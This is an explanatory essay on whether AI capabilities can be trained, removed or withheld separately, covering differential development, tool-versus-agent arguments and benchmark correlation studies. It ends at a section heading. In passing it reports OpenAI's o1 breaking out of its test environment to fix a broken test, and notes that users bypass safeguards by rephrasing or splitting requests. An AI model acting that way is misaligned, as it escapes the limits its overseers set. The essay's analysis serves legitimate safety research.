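# Can AI capabilities be advanced separately? Bundling in general-purpose training and the prospects for selective progress

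## What it means for AI capabilities to come bundled

Most of today's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems are general-purpose models. A single model can write software, translate a contract, answer questions about chemistry and look for security flaws in a company's network, although nobody built it specifically for any of those jobs. When a developer trains a better version, it usually improves at many things at once, including some that could help a person do serious harm. Researchers and policymakers therefore ask whether anyone can advance a chosen capability, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or proving theorems, while leaving the dangerous ones roughly where they are. The answer depends largely on how developers make these models.

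### How developers make general-purpose and narrow models

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, or weights. Training means showing the network examples, measuring how wrong its output is, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of a general-purpose model into stages. The first and broadest is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which all later training builds on.

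Predicting text well takes so many different abilities that training a base model to do it produces a general system. Some knowledge of law helps in predicting the next word of a court judgment, and some knowledge of programming helps with the next line of a program. Aguirre (2025) makes this point in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building autonomous general AI that outperforms people, in reply to those who call language models narrow because they only predict words.

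Later stages of training are more selective. Fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. This method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the answer or test the code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from these later stages, and from letting models compute for longer on each question, rather than from larger models alone. This shift matters for bundling because developers can pick particular skills to work on in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas in pretraining their main comparable choice is which data to include.

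A narrow model is trained for one task or a small family of tasks. It may use much the same type of network as a general-purpose model, but a chess network is trained on chess positions and scored on whether it wins. It may find moves that no human could foresee, as Aguirre observes, but it can only play chess. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives self-driving cars as its example of a narrow system. People disagree about where the border lies. Aguirre lists the protein predictor AlphaFold as narrow, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to several related problems.

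Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that most domain-specific models today are general models with some fine-tuning. A coding assistant may therefore retain a good deal of knowledge about Roman history and medicine that its users never need.

### Capability, bundling and agency

A capability is something a model can do when a person asks it to and gives it a fair chance. Developers usually measure a capability with a test, and because models answer with some randomness, the result is a probability of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, treats a task as within a model's reach only if that probability exceeds zero by a set margin, which excludes lucky guesses.

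Showing that a capability is absent is harder. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *K* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*K*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*K*. A model that fails 128 times out of 128 could still have a success rate of about 2.3%. That is too unreliable to be useful for most purposes, but an attacker who can make 200 independent attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

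AI capabilities are bundled when training that improves one also improves others. The scores in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for one of its newest models, look like an example. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, results rose on every test in the table: from 32% to 49% on one programming test, from 28% to 65% in simulated robotics, from 45% to 73% in reading charts and from 79% to 85% in protein design, with cybersecurity up as well.

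Such a table could result from transfer, meaning that training on one task caused the improvement on another, or from parallel effort, meaning that the company worked on each skill separately and shipped the results in one model. The scores are compatible with either explanation, or with a mixture. If transfer caused most of the improvement, holding back a single skill would be difficult, but if parallel effort did, the company could stop working on the skill that worries it.

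A hazardous capability is a skill that could help cause serious harm, such as exploiting software or making biological weapons. Many of these skills are dual use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, a tool that detects flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers break in. Dual use is a separate problem from bundling. When two different skills improve together, a better training method might make it possible to advance one without the other. But defenders and attackers use the same skill to find flaws, so no training method will separate the two uses, and the remaining decision is who may use it.

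The phrase "more powerful AI" also conflates skill at a single task, generality (how many tasks a model can do) and agency. Agency is the ability to pursue goals over many steps by choosing and taking actions with little supervision. Aguirre draws nearly the same distinctions under the names intelligence, generality and autonomy, and reserves the term "artificial general intelligence" for systems that are high in all three. Existing systems have these properties to different degrees. A chess program plays better than any human but has no generality. A self-driving car acts for long stretches without help, but only on roads. A chat model that answers one question at a time is very general but has little agency.

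A model's agency depends partly on the tools and software around it. Developers turn a model into an AI agent by adding tools, such as memory and a web browser, and software that lets it plan, act and check the results in a loop. The same model can therefore be a passive adviser in one product and an agent in another, and a test that leaves out the tools may understate what the model could do with them.

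### Training alone, removal and withholding

The question "Can AI capabilities be separated?" can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence about one as if it settled another.

Calling AI capabilities bundled may mean that developers can't train one skill without training others. They plainly can in some cases. Michaud and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which developers don't need to train on a broad corpus of text. It is much less obvious that developers can train advanced mathematics or programming separately, since those skills may draw on abilities that a model learns from other training.

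Asking whether AI capabilities can be advanced separately may mean asking whether developers can leave an unwanted skill out of a general model or remove it afterwards. Developers usually leave a skill out by data filtering, which means deleting examples that contain dangerous knowledge before pretraining so that the model never learns from them. Unlearning changes a finished model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills.

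The question may also be whether a company can keep a skill in the model but withhold it from users. Anthropic does this now. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The safeguards seem to make Fable only slightly less useful to ordinary users. On a test of scientific work, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

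An ordinary user might not notice any difference between these arrangements, since the model gives no help with hacking under any of them, but they differ when someone tries to get around them. A person who steals the model or finds a wording that gets past the safeguards can still use a withheld skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and that safeguards are easier to remove from models whose weights anyone can download. If the developer filtered the skill out, an attacker has to train it back in, which takes data and some expertise.

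The answers can also differ. It might be impossible to train a certain skill alone but possible to train a general model and then cut it down to that skill, a route that Michaud and colleagues investigate. A company's success at withholding a hazardous skill is no evidence of whether training can be selective, because the company has still advanced that skill along with everything else.

### Differential technological development

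Much of the interest in separability comes from an older idea about technology in general. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues restated the idea for governments and research funders, using low-emission energy as their model of a technology that reduces the harm from others. They recommended giving priority to safety technologies,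 defensive technologies and safer substitutes. They said the approach requires that people can anticipate or identify a technology's effects and can change its timing relative to others, and they judged that both are sometimes possible. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the idea but kept these conditions.

Bundling makes the condition about timing harder to meet. *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by Sandberg, who co-authored the 2022 paper, explains that people can often influence the order of inventions because many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another. Sandberg sees no strong reason, for example, why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Other inventions have a fixed order, since a telescope requires clear glass. A funder who wants vaccines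 before weapons can pay one laboratory and not another. But if a single training run improves a model's knowledge of both vaccine design and pathogens, the funder has no such choice. Proposals to restrict some AI capabilities while subsidising others face the same obstacle.

Differential development requires only that protective skills advance faster than hazardous ones, even if the two can't be fully separated. If a training method raises a protective skill quickly and a hazardous one slowly, defenders gain time, although the hazardous skill may eventually cross a dangerous threshold anyway. Bostrom called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective. Withholding capabilities can also serve differential development. In his example of nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities became available to many independent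 powers. A company that gives a model to vetted defenders first is attempting something similar, even though it has not separated the model's protective and hazardous skills.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The most common evidence is correlational: researchers compare the scores of many models on many tests to see whether models that do well on one test also do well on the rest. These correlations describe how capabilities change under current training methods, but they are weak evidence about what other methods could achieve. Developers with the most computing power and data usually use them to improve all capabilities at once, so scores would rise together even without any transfer between them.

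Controlled experiments deal with that problem. The researcher trains two models in the same way except for one ingredient, such as whether the training data includes computer code, and attributes any difference in the results to that ingredient. Because large training runs are expensive, these experiments tend to use small models and artificial tasks. Michaud and colleagues, for instance, found that small networks learned a difficult puzzle far more reliably when the training data also included its simpler components. They describe the puzzle as "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear how strong the effect is in real-world tasks.

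An existing system can show that something is possible. Michaud and colleagues write that the most competent AI systems in any particular domain are now general ones; a single narrow model that outperformed every general model in its field would be a counterexample. The absence of a strong narrow model is much weaker evidence that one is impossible. The reason may be technical, or companies may have found it more profitable to build one model for all their customers. Success in one field also may not carry over to another, particularly if the first has a clear measure of error and plenty of data.

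Researchers can also test for bundling by removing a skill and measuring what else the model loses. If programming ability disappears along with hacking ability, the two probably rely on some of the same parts of the network. If programming ability survives, the result is encouraging but needs a further check, because the model can fail tests of hacking while its weights still hold part of the skill. When Michaud and colleagues cut their small networks down to one task, a little retraining often restored some performance on another task that the cutting was meant to eliminate. The amount restored varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting point. A convincing removal experiment therefore includes a serious attempt to restore the skill and is repeated on several networks.

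## Theoretical arguments for and against separating skill from generality and agency

Several writers have tried to work out from general principles whether a very capable AI system must be general and whether it must be an agent. These questions differ because a system can be very general and have little agency, or the reverse. An argument that skill can be separated from agency may therefore not show that skill can be separated from hazardous knowledge.

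### General ability from bounded services

Writers on very advanced AI used to picture a single mind-like agent with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed an alternative called comprehensive AI services. His argument is roughly that people want AI because it performs tasks, and a separate service with a limited job can perform each task. Developing a new service is also a task, so AI services can do that too. If this is right, a society could obtain any capability it asked for, including ones nobody foresaw, without building one system that has all of them and acts independently. It could still build agents, but they would be one product among many.

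Drexler's example of a safe service is a translation system, which could become far better than any human translator and still produce only translations. He thought developers could limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge, and broad knowledge of the world improves translation. The services model therefore does little to address hazardous knowledge, since a system that translates chemistry textbooks well has to know some chemistry. Drexler also accepted that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

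The argument's weak point is its assumption that separate services will be good enough in practice. A single model that holds all the relevant context may do a complicated job better than twenty services that exchange messages. Drexler returned to the question in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but found that one language model could provide many. He conceded that this weakened his claim that a unitary general system would be more complicated to build, and that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought. But he also found support for his view, because language models acquire broad knowledge without acting in the world, and developers then fit them to focused roles. His model still describes much of how people use AI, though no longer how developers train it.

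*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues that specialised systems are also better engineering. Many objections to specialisation concern the boredom and injury that repetitive jobs cause human workers, so they don't apply to software. Integrated systems also extend risk to more users. The intruders who broke into Microsoft's cloud email in 2023, for example, may have endangered customers well beyond the American institutions they were targeting.

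The opposing argument that El-Mhamdi and colleagues find most compelling comes from statistics. Suppose you have one noisy measurement of each of three or more unrelated quantities. Stein's paradox is that there is a way to estimate them that always has a lower expected total squared error than using each measurement as its own estimate. If the *k* measurements are *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and each has a noise variance of 1, one such method multiplies each measurement by 1 − (*k* − 2)/(*x*₁² + … + *x*ₖ²). Learning the quantities together is therefore more accurate overall than learning each one separately, even though they are unrelated.

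El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that this result ignores how much computation is needed and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from, whereas a malicious contributor to a shared pool can corrupt everything learned from it. For selective advancement, a more direct answer is that the guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate of any one quantity may get worse. Somebody who cares only about protein structures can't infer from Stein's paradox that adding poetry to the training data will help. It may help if the subjects have something in common, but only experiments can establish that.

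El-Mhamdi and colleagues, however, call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many tasks, so a large company that sells a single service counts as specialised, even if its accountants and lawyers do many other tasks internally. By the same standard, a general-purpose model behind a narrow interface is specialised. They make a good case for offering narrow services, but they don't establish that a developer can train a narrow skill to a high level in isolation.

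### Whether a tool can match an agent

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that even a very general AI need not be an agent. His argument, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from how programmers write software. A program calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then either displays the result or carries out the action. Because these steps are separate, a programmer can write a program that calculates the best action without carrying it out. Google Maps, for example, ranks the possible routes, and the driver decides which to take. Karnofsky called such a system a tool and saw no reason why it would try to deceive its user.

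Karnofsky also considered the objection that a system needs to act to gather information. He answered that a tool could recommend what information to collect and explain why, and that people could give it more freedom in particular areas after checking that its recommendations worked.

The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* with an economic argument and an argument about intelligence. The economic argument is that human approval is slow. If a person's review takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process. People can also make the results worse. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. These drawbacks give companies and armies a reason to build agents, but they do not make a tool any less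 intelligent. Karnofsky had already answered that a race for power calls for security measures against reckless developers.

The argument about intelligence is more important for separability. Gwern observes that learning and reasoning are full of choices, such as which examples to study, how long to work on a question and when to consult a database. A system that makes these choices well gets more from the same resources, sometimes far more. Suppose a system has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 1,000 to locate the point to within a thousandth. If it can choose each example, it can test the midpoint, discard half the interval and repeat, which takes about ten examples. In general, for a permitted error of ε, the number of examples falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

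Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always match a tool by declining to act, and it will be better wherever acting helps.

The proof compares the best possible systems and assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Gwern grants that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, so a tool could still perform better on a fixed budget. The argument also uses the word "action" too broadly. Most of Gwern's examples take place inside a computation, such as concentrating on part of an image, picking the next training example, or tuning a setting. The halving procedure above chooses all its own data, yet it raises no concern about seizing power. These examples are good evidence that a system should control its own learning, but weak evidence that it must pursue goals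 in the world over many steps with little supervision, which is what makes agency dangerous.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, fits both readings. It reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after it began playing against itself. Acting was essential to its skill, as Gwern would expect, but it acted only on a Go board and could only play Go.

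A tool may also come to function as an agent through its users. *Tools want to become agents*, another forum post, describes someone asking a tool for the best plan that uses all their resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. Karnofsky's tool would only print this advice, but a user who has grown used to following its plans without checking them would carry it out.

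### Whether hard science requires planning

A more demanding argument is that building a great artificial scientist would also require building most of a capable agent. Hard scientific problems have too many possible approaches to try them all, so whoever solves one has to choose sub-problems, abandon approaches that fail and gather evidence in a sensible order. Doing this over many steps is planning, and a system that plans well enough to solve open scientific problems could also plan for other ends.

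Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of this view when he wrote that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", a passage that Karnofsky quotes and finds vague. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) argue that agency is a core element of how systems become more intelligent, because every action tests an expectation and a failed expectation corrects the system's picture of the world. They write, "Inquiry is a form of agency". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them on harder problems. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

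The most developed reply is a design called Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, break agency into three parts: intelligence, the means to act in the world, and goal-directedness. They propose to keep the intelligence, cut the means of acting to a minimum and eliminate the goals. Their system has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data and gives each a probability, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. For a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, it adds up what each theory *T* predicts, weighted by how probable the theory is given the data *D*:

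P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

If a theory with a 70% probability of being true implies that a drug has a 90% chance of working, and its only rival implies a 20% chance, the drug's overall chance of working is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. The inference machine outputs that number and keeps no memory of the exchange. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, users can ask what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist.

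Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictions are enough to design experiments. A researcher could, for example, list candidate experiments, ask what each theory predicts for each of them, and run the one on which the theories disagree most. This makes choosing an experiment a calculation, and a person still carries the experiment out.

This answers the claim that inquiry needs goals in the world fairly well, but it doesn't do as much to reduce the size of the search, since someone or something still has to come up with candidate experiments and theories. In the Scientist AI plan, training does much of that work. The system learns to approximate a single correct set of probabilities, and nothing that happens in the outside world rewards it for one answer over another. Bengio and colleagues take seriously the possibility that agency could emerge anyway and propose several measures against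 it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the design a bet that growth in capability can go into explanation instead of open-ended agency, and classes it among approaches that mostly depart from the standard way of training leading models.

Two features limit what the proposal offers for selective advancement. First, Bengio and colleagues plan to start by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, which would bring along whatever its earlier training taught it. Only the long-term version would be trained from scratch. They regard the short-term approach as a risk because models trained on human writing learn to imitate people, who have goals and sometimes lie. Second, a Scientist AI would know a great deal about every subject, including pathogens. A user could ask how likely a given route to a biological weapon is to succeed, so its operators would have to withhold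 some answers, much as companies do today.

The disagreement is then about whether planning skill carries over from science to other goals. Chess programs plan many moves ahead but can't plan anything else, so planning skill need not carry over. But science is much broader than chess, and a long research project involves budgets, equipment and colleagues as well as hypotheses. Researchers can measure how far autonomy has risen with scientific knowledge in existing models.

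### What a general agent must know about its world

One link between generality and knowledge has a mathematical proof. The "good regulator" theorem of 1970 was meant to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but its proof established much less. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for agents that pursue many goals.

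The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent sees the current state completely, behaves deterministically and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the length of its longest sequence. The agent counts as general if, for every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

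Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out each probability *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an outcome occurs half the time and an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points at depth 101 and 0.75 points at depth 10,001. So an agent that handles long sequences of sub-goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, even if its success rate is fairly poor.

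The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent must take a certain action 100 times, and it can bet that a particular outcome will occur either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. Its first move commits it to one of these bets. A competent agent picks the likelier bet, so it chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is small and switches to "at most *k*" as *k* rises. If it switches when *k* is around 30, the outcome has a probability of roughly 30% each time the agent takes the action.

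Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank with depth at about the predicted rate. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings, and showed that it also holds for less general agents. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) extends this work to agents that observe only their own history, so any knowledge of the environment must be stored in their memory.

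The theorem rules out training an agent to pursue long, varied goals in an environment while keeping it ignorant of how that environment works. But the result applies to one environment at a time, so an agent that can reach any position on a chessboard needs only a model of chess. The error bound is also loose for rare events. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn very unlikely transitions. A competent agent could therefore lack a particular piece of dangerous knowledge.

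The converse, that a world model brings agency, doesn't follow. A world model is a set of predictions about what would happen after each action. To get behaviour from it, someone has to add a goal and a procedure for choosing actions. The same predictions could serve an agent trying to reach a certain state, an agent trying to avoid it, or a forecaster who never acts. Richens and colleagues also prove that acting well doesn't always require a world model, since the behaviour of an agent that is optimal for goals it must achieve in the next step may reveal nothing about the probabilities of its actions' outcomes.

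But a world model does make it easier to build an agent. Richens and colleagues point out that a sufficiently accurate world model is enough to work out good actions for any well-defined goal, with no further experience. So most of the work of turning a knowledgeable passive system into an agent is already done.

### One general algorithm or many separate mechanisms

Much of this dispute comes from differing views of what a capable model has learned. It may have learned a very large number of mechanisms, each useful for a few tasks, such as conjugating French verbs or spotting a certain type of bug. Or most of its ability may come from one general problem-solving procedure that it applies to every task.

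If a model's skills depend on many separate mechanisms, a narrow system needs only the ones for its own field. It should match a general model in that field with much less training, and improving it should not give it unrelated skills. Developers should also be able to remove a hazardous skill from a general model and leave its other skills intact.

If there is one general algorithm, narrow systems should do well where data is plentiful and success is easy to measure, but stall on problems that require original reasoning. If a narrow system kept improving, it would be because training had produced the general algorithm, and the system should also learn unrelated tasks unusually fast. Removing a piece of knowledge would give only temporary protection, since the model could work much of it out again.

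Theory alone doesn't settle whether skill can be separated from generality and agency. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that any computation can be broken down into very simple specialised operations. This is true of every program, including a single general problem-solver, so it supports neither view. The proof by Richens and colleagues gives some support to the idea of a shared core, because it shows that an agent competent at a small set of simple goals already has, in principle, enough knowledge to pursue any goal in the same environment.

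Drexler's distinction between learning and competence removes some of the confusion, because a general learning method can produce narrow systems. AlphaZero used one learning method to master both chess and Go, but each trained network played only its own game. The harder question is whether a trained model can itself contain a general learning method. Language models seem to contain something like one, since they can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in a prompt.

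*Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?*, a forum essay, compares a system with 1,000 skills and no transfer between them to a system with 100 skills, each of which extends slightly beyond its training. If the second system can use each new success to reach a slightly more distant problem, it may eventually solve much more distant problems than the first. The second system would also be much harder to keep away from a forbidden subject. Real models could well lie between these extremes, with some mechanisms shared across skills and others not. Experiments on hierarchical skills in small networks test that possibility.

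The AI researcher Richard Ngo takes an intermediate position. He expects any AI that does groundbreaking science to be general by current standards, but hopes it will be much better at science than at taking over the world. Humans also have general intelligence, but evolution shaped them more for building societies than for mathematics, so they came to dominate the planet without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. An AI developed differently could have the opposite strengths.

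Ngo accepts that this advantage is temporary, because at some point systems will be capable enough to seize power even if that is one of their weaker skills. He cares about whether the first systems that can do the most valuable science arrive before that point. Yudkowsky thinks they will not, because he regards intelligence and agency as very strongly linked. Ngo is less sure, because evolution selected humans heavily for agency. He would be surprised if machines couldn't beat people at many intellectual tasks while having much less agency.

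## How strongly test scores rise and fall together across models

If training improves many capabilities at once, models that do well on one test should also do well on others, and in general they do. Researchers have compared hundreds of language models on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, and scores on nearly every pair of tests correlate positively. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Charles Spearman found it in human test scores in 1904 and proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, explained it.

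Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical fact that scores correlate from one possible explanation, that a single underlying ability causes the correlation. People often conflate the two, but whether capabilities can be advanced selectively depends on why the scores correlate.

### The first principal component

To measure how strong the pattern is, researchers usually calculate the first principal component of the test scores. They first rescale each test's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across models, so that every test counts equally. They then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. The total variance of *m* rescaled tests is *m*, so the component's share of the total is its variance divided by *m*.

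The average correlation *r* between the tests sets a minimum for this share. Suppose every test gets the same weight, 1/√*m*. The variance of the weighted sum is then the total of all variances and covariances divided by *m*. There are *m* variances of 1 and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances that average *r*, so the result is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The best weights can't do worse than equal weights, so

share ≥ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) / *m*

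This minimum is the exact share if all pairs of tests correlate equally. Four uncorrelated tests give 25%, four tests with an average correlation of 0.43 give at least 57%, and four with an average of 0.90 give at least 92.5%. Krakauer reports 92% for a group of models whose scores had an average correlation of 0.90, which matches the formula apart from rounding. For a later group with an average of 0.43, the reported share is 64%. This is above the minimum because some pairs of tests correlated much more strongly than others, and the component gives more weight to the strongly correlated tests.

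The share is therefore mostly another way of stating the average correlation. A figure such as 80% follows almost entirely from how similarly the tests rank the models and space their scores, so it is little evidence of what happens inside a model.

### What the studies found

Studies with quite different samples give broadly similar figures. Two of them cover models that developers have long since replaced. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyses base models, including some trained mainly on code. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) analyses base models and chat models separately. Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose result Krakauer summarises, had the largest sample of the studies in the table below. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and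 Oh, 2026) uses scores from a public leaderboard. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) also uses public leaderboard scores, collected in July 2026, with complete results for 96 model configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how much it reasons.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% | component |
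| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | 78.3% | component |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 70.8% | component |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% | factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | factor |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | component |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | component |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a principal component includes some of what is peculiar to each test, whereas factor analysis tries to isolate what the tests have in common. The choice of method can make a large difference. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, tested models on eight tasks in Danish and report 75% for the first principal component but 95% for a single factor.

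In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. The figures for language models are higher, but most of these samples mix weak older models with strong recent ones, as if a psychologist had tested children and adults together. The higher figures are therefore not evidence that language models have a more general kind of intelligence.

Researchers agree less about whether anything besides the general component matters. Ruan and colleagues found that three components explained about 97% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60, and notes that the number depends on the rule for counting factors as well as on the data. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that do not cover all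 the relevant abilities.

Zhu's own results show how two reasonable methods can give different results. Four of the twelve tests were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks that require many steps with tools. Zhu first asked whether these four formed a factor of their own, and by the rule fixed in advance they did not. Zhu then hid one economic test at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A single general index explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would explain.

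The two methods give different results because they use different standards. To count as a separate factor, a second dimension had to account for more variance than random data of the same size would produce. In a sample of 96, its eigenvalue (a component's variance, in units of one test) had to exceed 1.57, but it was only 0.91. A prediction test can detect a much smaller effect if it is consistent. The extra accuracy wasn't limited to economic tests, since three factors also predicted the other eight tests better. It disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data less well. Models most likely differ mainly in their general level, with some smaller differences in their relative strengths that a single score doesn't capture.

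### Size, release date and effort

A strong general component would appear if training on one skill improved the others, but it would also appear for other reasons. Larger models do better on most tests. Later models have better data, better training methods and more computing power. Nearly all developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and they know which tests customers and journalists will look at.

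Researchers can correct for some of this. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 varied tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

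Kearns also fitted a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn determine the scores. In a standard analysis, one factor had accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets this as removing a factor that mostly reflected size, but the size adjustment probably didn't cause the split. The new model also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the limit at 100%, and rescaling alone gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Whether one factor appears dominant can therefore depend on how a researcher treats scores near the ends of the scale. The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence of the effect of size.

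Release date has a similar effect. In Krakauer's sample, it accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the test. Removing the trend over time lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was wide enough that there may have been no change. A good deal of the correlation remains after both corrections. But the corrected figures don't measure transfer either, because the trend includes real progress. If transfer helped later models improve at everything, removing the trend also removes some of that effect.

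No correction of this kind deals with the developers' own choices. Suppose companies have different budgets, each company divides its budget equally between four skills, and training on one skill does nothing for the others. If budgets account for 90% of the variance in each score and luck for the rest, every pair of tests will correlate at 0.90 and the first component will explain 92.5% of the variance. These figures are almost exactly the same as those for Krakauer's most strongly correlated group of models, even though the example has no transfer between skills.

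*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the two extremes as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve performance only by raising that ability. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything, so test scores look much the same as in the deep world.

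A third, intermediate possibility is that different tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities, which resembles the picture of many separate mechanisms. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that such overlap can produce a positive manifold without any general ability. If two tests each depend equally on 100 independent mechanisms and share 70 of them, their scores will correlate at 0.7. A developer could then partly separate the two skills by improving the 30 mechanisms that only one of them uses.

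Correlations also don't show how fast each score rose, because they rescale every test to the same variance. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by about 34 points a year on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Some of that gap may be due to MMLU scores nearing their ceiling. Still, a useful skill and a hazardous one could correlate perfectly while one advanced several times as fast as the other, and differential development depends on that difference in speed.

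Nearly all the models in these samples are general-purpose. Narrow models, such as protein predictors and chess programs, can't answer law exam questions, so the correlations leave them out.

### Whether the general component is weakening

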